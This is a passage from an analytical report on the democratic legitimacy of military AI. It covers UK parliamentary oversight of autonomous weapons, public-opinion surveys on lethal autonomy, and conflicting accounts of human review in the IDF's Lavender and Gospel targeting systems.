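In Britain, a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, asked the government for much of this in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*. The Lords had set up the committee that January to examine AI in weapon systems. According to UK Parliament's summary of the report, *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee wanted "democratic endorsement" of autonomous weapons, which would involve greater public understanding, a larger role for Parliament in decisions, and continued public confidence.

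O'Neill's argument is a reason for caution about the last element, public confidence. A government should keep that confidence only if it deserves it, and the other two elements would help people judge whether it does.

The government replied in February 2024. The table sets out its answers on democratic control, based on the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024).

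| The committee's recommendation | The ministry's answer |
|---|---|
| Define fully and partially autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Give Parliament enough time and information, and do not use secrecy to avoid accountability | Agreed on the importance of accountability and promised to share secret matters through "appropriate mechanisms" |
| Engage with the public | Cited its contacts with experts and campaigners, and said that defence does not usually consult or poll the public at large |
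| Publish annual spending on AI | Said that the cost of AI is hard to separate from the cost of larger programmes |
| Publish the ethics panel's membership, agendas and minutes, with an annual transparency report | Promised the membership and minutes, and was considering regular reports |

The ministry refused to define autonomous weapons because it feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban. A ban might then cover systems that could act autonomously if British controls did not prevent it. The worry about treaty negotiations is coherent, but the refusal makes oversight at home harder. If a member of Parliament asks how many fully autonomous weapons the country has, the ministry cannot give a number without deciding what to count. It could adopt a definition solely for reports to Parliament and state that the definition does not affect its negotiating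 position.

The Lords debated the reply on 19 April 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Friday 19th April 2024*, 2024). Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, gave the government "two cheers". He welcomed its commitment to human control and its plans to license operators, but complained that ministers had accepted the principle of parliamentary accountability without showing how they would achieve it. The defence minister, the Earl of Minto, answered that humanitarian law already governed these weapons and that defining them would not make their use more lawful, as Computer Weekly reported.

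Labour, which won power in July 2024, has also relied on existing law. In June 2025 Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, called compliance with humanitarian law "absolutely essential", according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

The Ministry of Defence published the ethics panel's terms, membership and minutes, but the panel can only advise. Its December 2025 meeting was its first since February, and members asked to meet more often, according to the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). They also thought that the ministry's plans for a new policy paid too little attention to trust, and that officials should explain the limitations of AI products as well as their benefits. O'Neill would probably approve of that advice.

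The ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, according to the campaign group Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. It has also given £100 million to a taskforce for rapid AI development, and ministers exempted the taskforce from some standard financial and procedural controls. An exemption can be reasonable if the controls only cause delay, but citizens need to know which controls no longer apply and what replaced them.

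Parliament has continued to question the government. In a June 2026 debate, Baroness Helic, a Conservative peer, asked what it was doing to build international controls, as reported in UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns*. That October, an MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The minister's answer, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), listed a United Nations resolution, follow-up talks and work with NATO, but did not mention binding rules.

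Britain's use of military AI is expanding. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe an August agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and a September partnership with the United States. They call for mandatory testing and openness about how the forces use AI. Publishing the panel's minutes made the process more open, but none of these developments gave Parliament a formal role in deciding whether to field an autonomous weapon.

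### The case against further consent

The British government's position, and some of the speeches in the Lords, suggest an argument that the public has already given all the consent it needs to:

1. Elected ministers control the armed forces, and voters can remove those ministers.
2. The system is accurate, so it harms fewer people by mistake than the alternatives would.
3. The forces use it lawfully.
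4. Therefore, citizens do not need to give any further consent.

This argument is serious because nobody asks voters to approve each new radar or artillery shell, and soldiers can die because of delays. Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces who sat on the committee, told the Lords that the use of lethal force was already "remarkably well regulated". He feared that too much caution would deny British troops the benefits of AI. He declared in the debate that he advised three companies with an interest in AI for defence.

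**Elected control.** Voters cannot punish a minister over a system they have never heard of, and they choose a government on dozens of issues at once. Parliament also represents people who voted for other parties. The Institute for Government's *The legislative process* (2022) makes this point about new laws, arguing that their democratic legitimacy comes from Parliament's approval, not just from the government's election victory.

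A defender can reply that citizens in a representative government delegate defence because they lack the time and the secret information to manage it. But people who delegate a job keep the right to ask how it is going and to end the arrangement, so this argument supports oversight and the power to withdraw a system.

Claims about a military AI system's accuracy often come from its maker or user. Shabibi examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. Civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, though this does not prove that AI caused the increase. A more accurate system can also make more errors in total if it selects more targets. Staff who choose 100 targets and get 10 percent wrong make 10 errors, while a system that chooses 1,000 and gets 5 percent wrong makes 50.

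There is a strong case for some automated weapons. Lord Hamilton, another member of the committee, cited Phalanx, a gun that can protect a warship's sailors by automatically shooting at approaching missiles. But Phalanx has a narrow task. Identifying suspected fighters is harder, because officials must decide who counts as a fighter before anyone can calculate a program's error rate. Even a very accurate program therefore depends on that policy choice, which legislators may want to examine.

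**Lawfulness.** Humanitarian law leaves governments a lot of discretion. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but two governments could follow that rule in good faith and accept very different risks. It also does not require that citizens agree to those risks.

The Ministry of Defence does more than promise to obey the law. Britain reviews new weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and the ministry says it would review a weapon again if an update changed it materially. These reviews are valuable, but they establish whether a weapon is lawful, and a country may have good reasons to reject a lawful weapon. Whether an attack was lawful can also remain in dispute long afterwards. According to Cole and Wilkinson, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran has "reasonable grounds to believe"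 that the Minab school strike was a potential war crime.

A military AI system that is accurate, lawful and under elected control may still lack democratic legitimacy, because citizens may have received no explanation of it and have no way to correct a mistake. They do not need to consent separately to every product, however. A legislature could authorise a class of systems in one law, with limits and regular reports, and leave the choice of products to the military.

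### The double black box

This solution assumes that legislators can find out what they need to know. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes this information harder to get. Her 2025 book describes national security AI as a "double black box". The outer box is the secrecy of security operations, and the inner one is the opacity of the algorithms (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025, *The Double Black Box*, podcast interview).

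Secret operations and opaque software are harder to oversee together than separately. If an operation is secret but uses ordinary methods, a legislator with security clearance can read the order and question the officer who gave it. If software is opaque but public, outside researchers can run thousands of tests on it. When a secret operation uses opaque software, the researchers can't test it, and the legislator may read every document without learning why the software selected a target.

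Patel's review describes how military AI can weaken oversight. Government lawyers may struggle to trace the data used to train an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know how much autonomy a weapon has, why it failed or whether it contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Members of Congress may also have little desire to investigate, because both parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

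Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk uses of AI and ban it from nuclear command and control. The executive branch would have to report to Congress on its use of AI, much as it does on covert action. It would also have to notify Congress of certain decisions, as the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires when a president sends forces into hostilities. A joint congressional committee would specialise in AI.

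Patel objects that these models assume separate, identifiable events. A covert operation has a beginning, but a system that supports commanders may run continuously. Congress would have to decide what should trigger a report, and its members and staff might lack the expertise to understand the answer.

Legislators could meet part of this objection by choosing triggers in advance. For example, they could require a report when:

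- the military first uses a system in a new war;
- a system that used to detect objects starts to rank targets;
- the error rate in tests rises above a set level;
- a strike that the system helped to plan kills civilians.

These triggers work only if the military keeps records of where it used AI. Participants at the December 2025 meeting of the British ethics panel suggested that military doctrine should address how to track both the many small decisions that different AI systems inform and how people checked them.

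Legislators could also make more information public. The US government already publishes redacted opinions of the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance, and Patel suggests reviewing documents about AI for release in a similar way. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems each year, and Congress could require unclassified summaries of those lists. It could also guarantee minimum staffing for the agencies' internal watchdogs and have them report directly to its committees.

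In *Predicting Enemies*, a 2018 article that already used the phrase "double black box", Deeks argues that the military would also benefit from explaining how and on what legal basis it uses predictive algorithms, because doing so would improve its decisions and increase public support. Patel is less hopeful, because agencies prefer secrecy and their explanations could be boilerplate. Specific reporting duties are harder to satisfy with boilerplate than a general promise of transparency.

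### A reliable secret system and a popular unreliable one

Suppose a defence minister introduces a program that identifies enemy vehicles. It is wrong once in 1,000 cases, while human analysts are wrong once in 50. For five years the program saves civilian lives, and the ministry keeps its existence secret.

The program has good results but almost no input or throughput legitimacy. An earlier public debate might have delayed the program and led to more deaths, which could be a good moral reason to use it without one. But a morally defensible decision can still lack democratic legitimacy, just as a competent doctor can choose the right treatment and still fail to ask a conscious patient for consent. The citizens in this example were lucky that the program was good, because the same secrecy would have hidden a bad one equally well.

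Now suppose the minister had told a committee of legislators with security clearance about the program, given the committee's inspector access to test results, and let the committee stop the program. The public would know no more than before, but the program would be much more legitimate. Even so, citizens should at least know that this kind of program exists and what limits apply to it.

In another country, a party promises to buy attack drones that select their own targets. Published tests show that the drones mistake civilian lorries for military ones in a quarter of cases. The party explains this honestly and wins the election.

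The purchase has strong input legitimacy, which would be much weaker if the party had hidden the tests. But voters can accept risks only for themselves. They cannot waive the legal protection of lorry drivers in another country, so their support does not entitle the government to use the drones on roads with civilian traffic. The drones might still be acceptable in a test area or against unmanned boats far from shipping. Officers who refuse to use the drones on a busy road would be following the law and relying on the drones to the right degree.

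If the enemy starts to disguise its vehicles, the secret program's error rate might rise from one in 1,000 to one in ten, and nobody outside the ministry could notice or intervene. In the country with the drones, voters can read about each failure and change their minds. That may happen too late for the people already harmed, so public support cannot replace testing.

### Whose consent counts

A government's democratic legitimacy depends mainly on its own citizens. They pay for the armed forces, may have to serve in them, and can remove the people in charge. But military AI also affects allies and the people who live where it is used.

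A military system can harm allies whose voters have no control over it. British voters had no say in the criteria Patriot used to classify the Tornado as a missile. Allied governments can agree on limits, shared test results and joint investigations, and each parliament can hold its own ministers to those agreements. Democratic control is harder when a country depends on an ally's technology. Cole and Wilkinson report worries in Westminster about a "kill switch" that would give a foreign government, instead of Parliament, the power to withdraw a system.

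Civilians in a war zone usually face the greatest danger and have the least say. Some political theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should help make it. If that gave enemy civilians a veto, a country could hardly defend itself, since few people would agree to attacks on their own towns. More plausibly, the attacking country owes these civilians protection, an honest investigation when an attack harms them, and an explanation and compensation when the attack was wrong. If forces operate in a friendly country, its government can also give or refuse consent on its people's behalf.

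These civilians' views also matter for practical reasons. Henschke, a philosopher, predicts that people would deeply distrust an invading force if they knew that AI made many of its strategic decisions, even if the force obeyed the laws of war and had come to help them. Sparrow predicts that AI might win people over if it reduced civilian casualties, but that a soldier at a checkpoint who said a computer had sent them there would probably have the opposite effect.

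Cole and Wilkinson report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. It was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. Even if Russia were a democracy and its voters had endorsed the drone after a full debate, those three people would have had no say in the decision.

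## What surveys show about public trust

Surveys generally show that most people accept many military uses of AI but are uneasy about machines that kill without a human decision. How uneasy they are depends heavily on what researchers tell them before asking.

### Which uses people accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the widest recent survey. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Fieldwork ran from January 28 to March 2, 2026, so it was almost over when the war with Iran began.

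Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The table shows the average ratings in three of the countries.

| Use of AI | UK | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.39 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.08 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.06 |
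| Identifying potential targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 |

The last use, an autonomous weapon, was rated lowest in all nine countries, but its average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain. People were mildly favourable to identifying targets for air strikes, which is close to what Maven does. These averages leave out people who felt unable to judge. Between 23 and 33 percent of people in the three countries gave the autonomous weapon no rating.

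Respondents in the same samples agreed much more firmly with the principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with averages above 6 out of 7 in all three countries. That is hard to reconcile with a rating near 4 for a machine that makes such decisions on its own. The wording may explain part of the gap. Participants read about an AI-controlled "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", and some may have pictured a system like Patriot shooting down missiles. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that the ethical debate centres on offensive weapons.

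They then combined the six ratings into one index and looked for attitudes that predicted it. The best predictor was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefits went with 0.45 points more support, so people at opposite ends of that scale would differ by about 2.7 points, other things being equal. Willingness to use military force came second, with a difference of about one point between the ends of its scale. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy predicted lower ratings for the autonomous weapon but did not predict the index, which suggests that people who object to such weapons do not generally extend the objection to satellite analysis or evacuation routes.

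Unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because its adversaries will. An experiment with 2,500 Americans fits this explanation. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. But competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. The two views are compatible, since a citizen can want the weapon if others have it and still prefer that nobody had it.

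### How the risk of mistakes changes preferences

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) surveyed 999 American adults in June 2022 to test whether people would still oppose an autonomous weapon if it made fewer mistakes than a human. Participants read about an imaginary UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria, in which a commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village. They said whether the commander should use a drone with a human pilot selecting the target or one with a computer program selecting it.

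Some participants read nothing about accuracy. Others read that the drones had been equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents in previous operations, or that the piloted drone had been more likely to make that mistake.

| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | About 61% |
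| Much higher for the piloted drone | About 66% |

The paper reports the first figure, and the other three are calculated from its odds ratios for each step (2.0, 10.2 and 1.2). The last step was not statistically significant. A modest advantage in accuracy therefore persuaded about half of the participants, and a larger one persuaded few more.

Part of the initial opposition came from a belief that the autonomous drone was less accurate. In a separate survey, 300 Americans who read the scenario without any figures guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55 percent risk of misidentifying its target, compared with 37 percent for the piloted one. But even when the risks were equal, roughly seven in eight people still chose the human pilot, and about a third did so when the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake. One participant wrote that killing "needs to be done by human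 hands".

Accountability affected participants' choices less than the debate over autonomous weapons would suggest. Some participants also read that officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians, but this did not make them detectably more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought that legal accountability would be harder to establish for the autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it. Accountability may still matter for legitimacy, because people can choose a weapon for other reasons and still expect an inquiry if a strike goes wrong.

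Two features of the experiment limit what the 61 percent means. Participants had to pick a drone and could not call off the strike, so some of them may have opposed both options. The experiment also gave them error rates for each drone, which citizens in a real war seldom get.

A newer experiment extends the result beyond the United States. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues describe a survey in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which the Peace Research Center Prague announced in 2026. They varied the information about targeting risks and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded similarly to the risks. The type of enemy had no significant effect, which weakens the suspicion that earlier participants accepted autonomous drones only because the targets were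 terrorists. Support for autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three countries.

### Trust in the system and trust in its users

A citizen can think that a weapon works well and still distrust it. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, measured these two attitudes separately in three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. They varied the division of work between human and machine. Moving from full human control to full machine autonomy had little effect on trust in the system's reliability, but interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another, fell as autonomy increased.

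People also blamed a drone's operator less for a mistake that killed civilians when the drone had more autonomy. That is reasonable, because the operator had less control. It matters for democratic legitimacy whether people then blame a commander, a minister or a manufacturer instead, or blame no one. If they blame no one, a government could reduce public anger over civilian deaths by giving its weapons more autonomy.

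The result on reliability seems to contradict the 300 Americans who guessed that an autonomous drone would make more errors. The difference may come from the method. Those 300 people estimated the risk for both drones side by side, which invites a comparison, while in many survey experiments each participant reads about only one system.

British participants in a small study also distinguished the technology from the people behind it. *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, 2024) draws on four online focus groups held in May 2022 with 20 people aged 18 to 70. One of the researchers worked at the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

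One participant said that "it's just hard to trust a computer", while another trusted the military "to some degree". A third argued that any technology is only as good as the people who create it. Several wanted to know who would answer for mistakes. Nearly four years before the strike on Minab, one asked whether the programmer, the person overseeing the drone, or the people in the room would be responsible if an AI system decided to bomb a compound that turned out to be a school.

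Participants accepted that the armed forces must keep some things from the public, since an enemy would learn them too. But one argued that the public "can know the greater ethical argument" even if it cannot know military secrets, and that a vote is worth less if the voter is ignorant.

Some participants separated trust in AI from trust in the military, but the sample of 20 volunteers, recruited through a university's lists and social media, cannot be used to estimate how many people do. The researchers had also planned questions about trust, so participants might not have made the distinction unprompted.

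National polls show how much confidence in the military can change. The Reagan Institute, a Washington policy centre, asks Americans each year how much trust and confidence they have in the military. The share answering "a great deal" was 70 percent in 2018, 45 percent in November 2021 and 49 percent in November 2025, according to the *2025 National Defense Survey* (Reagan Institute, 2025). It then fell to 41 percent in 2026, according to *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (Seck, 2026). The *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (Reagan Institute, 2026) describes this as the lowest level since the series began, although Americans still trust the military more than any other institution the survey covers.

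AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in trust. Trust has fallen 29 points since 2018, but 25 of those points were lost by late 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. The latest drop followed both the war with Iran and a bitter election year, and the poll cannot separate their effects.

Party loyalty clearly affects confidence in the armed forces. Between November 2024 and November 2025, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the share with a great deal of confidence fell by 17 points to 33 percent among people who had voted for Kamala Harris, and rose by 13 points to 69 percent among Trump voters. People may have good reasons to trust the same forces more or less under a new commander-in-chief, but such a change is weak evidence about any particular system those forces use.

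The 41 percent also does not mean that the other 59 percent distrust the military. In 2025 a further 28 percent had "some" confidence.

Public views of the military and of military AI seem to be only loosely related. In the 2025 survey of 2,507 adults, 27 percent called more integration of AI into US military systems a good idea, 24 percent called it a bad one, and 47 percent said it was too soon to say. The share in favour had risen seven points since 2023, while the share with strong confidence in the military had risen only three. In the nine-country survey, Americans who most trusted the United States to behave responsibly in the world supported military AI more than those who trusted it least, but only by about a third of a point.

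### Why the answers vary

Small changes in wording can produce very different headlines. Morning Consult polled Americans for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, on February 25, 2026, three days before the war with Iran. Its *Flash Survey* (2026) reports that 79 percent wanted a human to always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

In the second week of the war, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,200 adults that included two questions about decisions to use lethal force. Seventy-five percent agreed that these decisions should involve "meaningful human judgment". Yet 29 percent agreed that AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a life, and 57 percent disagreed. Since 75 and 29 add up to 104, at least 4 percent of respondents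 must have agreed with both statements.

Those people's answers may have been consistent, since "should involve" describes a general rule, while "ever" covers even the rarest emergency, such as a swarm of missiles heading for a ship. But a campaigner could accurately quote the first result, and a manufacturer the second.

A single sentence of background can change survey answers. The Reagan Institute repeated its question about integrating AI after telling respondents either that military experts believe AI can give the United States an advantage over China, or that US policy often requires human oversight of AI, especially in lethal situations. After either statement, the share calling more integration a good idea rose from 27 percent to 38 or 39 percent. Most of the increase came from people who had thought it too soon to say. Both statements favoured military AI, and an unfavourable one,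 such as a sentence about a school hit by mistake, might have moved as many people the other way.

*A drone by any other name* (2018) reports surveys from 2014 and 2015 in which support for civilian drones depended on their purpose and the trustworthiness of their users. The term used for the drones and their degree of autonomy had little effect. These findings may not apply to weapons, but campaigners and defence ministries who argue over the phrase "killer robots" could be overestimating its effect on public support.

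When a survey question gives no scenario, respondents have to imagine their own. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites Ipsos surveys for the campaign group Human Rights Watch in which about 61 percent of respondents across many countries opposed autonomous weapons. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka object that such figures may partly reflect opposition to war in general. Their own experiment avoids this problem by comparing two ways to carry out the same strike, but its results depend on the details of that strike.

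Most people also know little about military AI. Participants in the British focus groups assumed that the armed forces already used many kinds of AI, and some could not say whether they had learned about a weapon from the news or from a film. Jungherr and colleagues think that people who lack this knowledge rely on their general opinion of AI. If so, support for targeting software could fall after bad experiences with chatbots or rise after the release of a popular app, even if the software itself had not changed.

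### What a poll can show about legitimacy

Polls can still test what governments claim about the public. If a minister says voters have accepted autonomous weapons, an average rating of 3.89 out of 7 in Britain is good evidence against it. Polls also help show which limits people want. The autonomous weapon came last in all nine countries, so a legislature that wants to respect public opinion has reason to look at that use first. Nearly half of Americans say it is too soon to judge, so their government should not treat the lack of protest as consent.

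People who answer a poll do not authorise anything by doing so. Suppose that 70 percent of a country approves of "using AI to find military targets", and the defence ministry then buys a program that ranks individuals for attack by analysing their phone calls. The people who approved may have been thinking of finding tanks. Even if they had this kind of program in mind, they set no limits on it, appointed no inspector and have no way to withdraw it.

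Morning Consult found that 75 percent of Americans thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Officials can learn from this poll what they would have to demonstrate to the public, but it cannot replace testing.

Public disapproval still matters after a legislature has authorised a system, because it gives legislators a reason to look at the system again.

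Consultation can produce better evidence than a quick poll, because participants have time to learn, hear objections and change their minds. Some members of the British focus groups wanted a public conference or consultation on military AI, though one doubted that the military would listen. Researchers could poll the same people before and after such an event. The opinions they still held afterward would be a better guide for legislators than quick poll answers.

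### Public opinion and the Martens Clause

Public opinion may also bear on international law through the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions contains a modern version, which says that in cases no treaty covers, civilians and combatants still have the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

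Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons argue that most people oppose these weapons, that this opposition expresses the public conscience, and that using the weapons would therefore violate the Martens Clause. *Algorithmic Aversion?* notes that lawyers interpret the clause differently, but that appeals to public conscience have helped start negotiations on banning other weapons.

The survey evidence complicates this argument. Opposition fell from 93 percent to about 39 percent when people read a favourable error rate, which does not look like a settled conviction. Chinese respondents are also more supportive than Americans, Brazilians or Germans, so it is unclear whose conscience counts. Zwald and colleagues think their findings bear on whether the clause can justify a ban. If autonomy hardly affects how reliable people think a weapon is, campaigners cannot assume that the public rejects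 these weapons as unreliable.

Yet a change of mind can be an act of conscience. The participants who switched to the autonomous drone had learned that it was less likely to kill civilians, and concern for civilians is a moral reason. On this reading, participants held a stable principle of protecting the innocent and applied it according to the facts. People in four very different countries responded to the risks in the same way, which supports this interpretation. The shift that DiGiuseppe and colleagues observed is harder to describe as conscience, because it came from news that other countries were building the weapons.

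Conscience also suggests a considered judgment, but people often answer surveys without much deliberation. Millar (2015), in *How to Engage the Public*, discusses how to consult people about autonomous weapons in the spirit of the clause. A government or campaign could make a stronger appeal to the public conscience if people had heard the arguments about accuracy, responsibility and human dignity before they answered.

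Some public opposition does not depend on accuracy, but less than campaigners' polls suggest. About a third of the Americans in the drone experiment preferred a human pilot even if that meant far more civilian deaths. The others might support a ban today because they doubt that the machines are accurate enough, but stop supporting it if tests proved them wrong. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka therefore advise campaigners not to rely only on warnings about accidents.

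## Where operator trust and democratic legitimacy conflict or support each other

Many people want a human to make the decision to kill, so governments often promise that a person will approve every strike. That promise can reassure citizens but leave operators with a job they cannot do well. Operator trust and democratic legitimacy can also conflict over secrecy and the number of targets a system produces. Some measures, such as outside regulation, may serve both.

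### Human approval and the moral crumple zone

The argument that human approval can set the two standards against each other has four steps:

1. Citizens accept military AI more readily when a person approves each strike.
2. People are bad at checking a machine that is usually right, especially when they have little time.
3. When a wrongful strike gets through, the person who approved it takes the blame.
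4. Therefore, a rule that reassures citizens can give operators an impossible job and hide the real causes of mistakes.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

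Each premise is open to challenge. Polls support the claim that citizens want human approval, but in one drone experiment, about half of the Americans switched to the autonomous drone after reading that it made fewer mistakes. So a low error rate can also reassure some people.

Hawley's work on Patriot supports the claim that people supervise automation badly, but how well they do it depends largely on the job. In the experiments on automation bias, people deferred less when they could check the advice against evidence in front of them. An army that gave reviewers time, independent evidence and real freedom to refuse might get useful checks from them.

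Blame does not always fall on the operator. Central Command disciplined nobody for the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18, although an Army board had recommended a reprimand. In survey experiments, people blamed a drone's operator less when the drone had more autonomy. This finding also suggests that a formal approval step may draw blame to operators who had only seconds to decide, because it makes them look in control.

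It can be fair to hold someone responsible without giving them direct control. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and a pilot who tried to correct it would make a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch closely and remains responsible, which is reasonable because pilots train for the task and know what a normal launch looks like. A reviewer who sees only a name and a score, without the evidence behind them, is in a much worse position.

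### Lavender and Gospel

The war in Gaza that began in October 2023 is the hardest case for this argument, because accounts disagree about how much human reviewers did. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two programs, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender, to help find targets. Gospel suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use, while Lavender concerns people.

In an official account updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, describes it as a machine-learning program that estimates how likely each person is to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phone numbers, could raise a person's score.

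Abraham reported in *Lavender* (April 2024) that the Israeli army had marked tens of thousands of people as suspects with little human oversight. +972 Magazine, which published the investigation, said it relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that they themselves normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to check that the person was male (reprinted in Longreads, 2024).

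Fortune (2024) reported, based on sources' accounts it could not verify, that the list reached 37,000 people and that officers knew the system was only 90 percent accurate. If this means that one in ten people on the list was not a militant, 3,700 people were wrongly listed. Checking a person's sex would catch only the women among them. If a tenth of the 3,700 were women, the check would remove 370 people and leave 3,330 wrongly listed.

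The IDF's account and the Post's later reporting differ from this one, and from each other.

| | Abraham's sources | IDF | The Post's sources, in the NZ Herald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on a target | About 20 seconds, for one source | Not stated | Three minutes to five hours |
| Evidence needed besides the software | Often only that the person was male | An analyst's independent examination | One piece of human intelligence instead of the earlier two, but sometimes none |
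| Human approval | Often a "rubber stamp" | An intelligence officer approves the target and a commander decides on the strike | An officer signs off, but senior commanders did not learn which findings came from algorithms |

These accounts can partly be reconciled. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that the IDF was describing what the tools were for and how the process should work, while the unnamed officers described what happened under pressure in the first weeks. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, also noted that the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20-second checks. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, gave a more favourable account, in which the software's suggestions were only preliminary and went to lawyers and senior intelligence officers. Mimran said these reviewers sometimes rejected the suggestions.

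Elliott doubted that the reviewers could keep up. The Israeli Air Force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time. On those figures, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment on the article that a lawyer need not review every target, and that Elliott had relied too readily on unnamed sources. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza in the first days, so few of the targets could have been urgent enough to justify shortcuts.

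The 20-second checks seem to have been short largely because commanders wanted targets quickly, since staffing alone would not explain them. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the centre that produced targets. If 100 of them were vetting people at any one time, they could have spent three minutes on each of 37,000 people in under 19 hours, or five hours on each in about 11 weeks. The real workload was heavier, because people moved and the centre also handled buildings.

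The 20-second figure comes from one unnamed source, so it is weak evidence of how long the average check took. The Post also found a source who said that sometimes the only corroboration required was confirming that the target was male, though the two investigations may have shared sources. The IDF has an interest in defending its conduct, and an account of its rules doesn't show how well soldiers followed them. Most likely, checks varied greatly and some were nominal early in the war, though only the IDF's own records could show how many.

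The Post's report about senior commanders may matter more than the number of seconds. One former official was not sure that even the people who prepared the intelligence reports knew which findings came from software. A commander who doesn't know that a finding came from an algorithm cannot judge how far to rely on it. Yet under IDF rules the commander decides whether to strike and so is the natural person to answer for a mistake, which comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

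Some operators trusted the software. The London Review of Books quoted a soldier from the +972 investigation who had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" and said the machine "did it coldly". A lack of emotion does not make a prediction accurate, though it may be an advantage in a reviewer. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use, so soldiers may have had little chance to learn where their trust was misplaced.

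### Secrecy

The argument about secrecy starts from what each group needs to know:

1. Operators can rely on a system to the right degree only if they know when it fails.
2. Citizens can judge a system only if they know something about its failures too.
3. An enemy who learns when the system fails can exploit those failures.
4. Therefore, a military cannot tell citizens everything it should tell operators, and the secrecy that protects the system can weaken its legitimacy.

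For example, the IDF reportedly used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians remained in an area. A soldier told the Post that analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower and divided the count by the area's estimated population. If the result for a building was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander, who would decide whether to bomb it.

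The method misses people whose phones are off or out of power, and children who don't own one. Suppose all 1,000 residents of an area are at home. If 500 are children without phones and half of the adults have flat batteries, the tower detects 250 phones. The software then reports 25 percent occupancy and shows a green light, although nobody has left.

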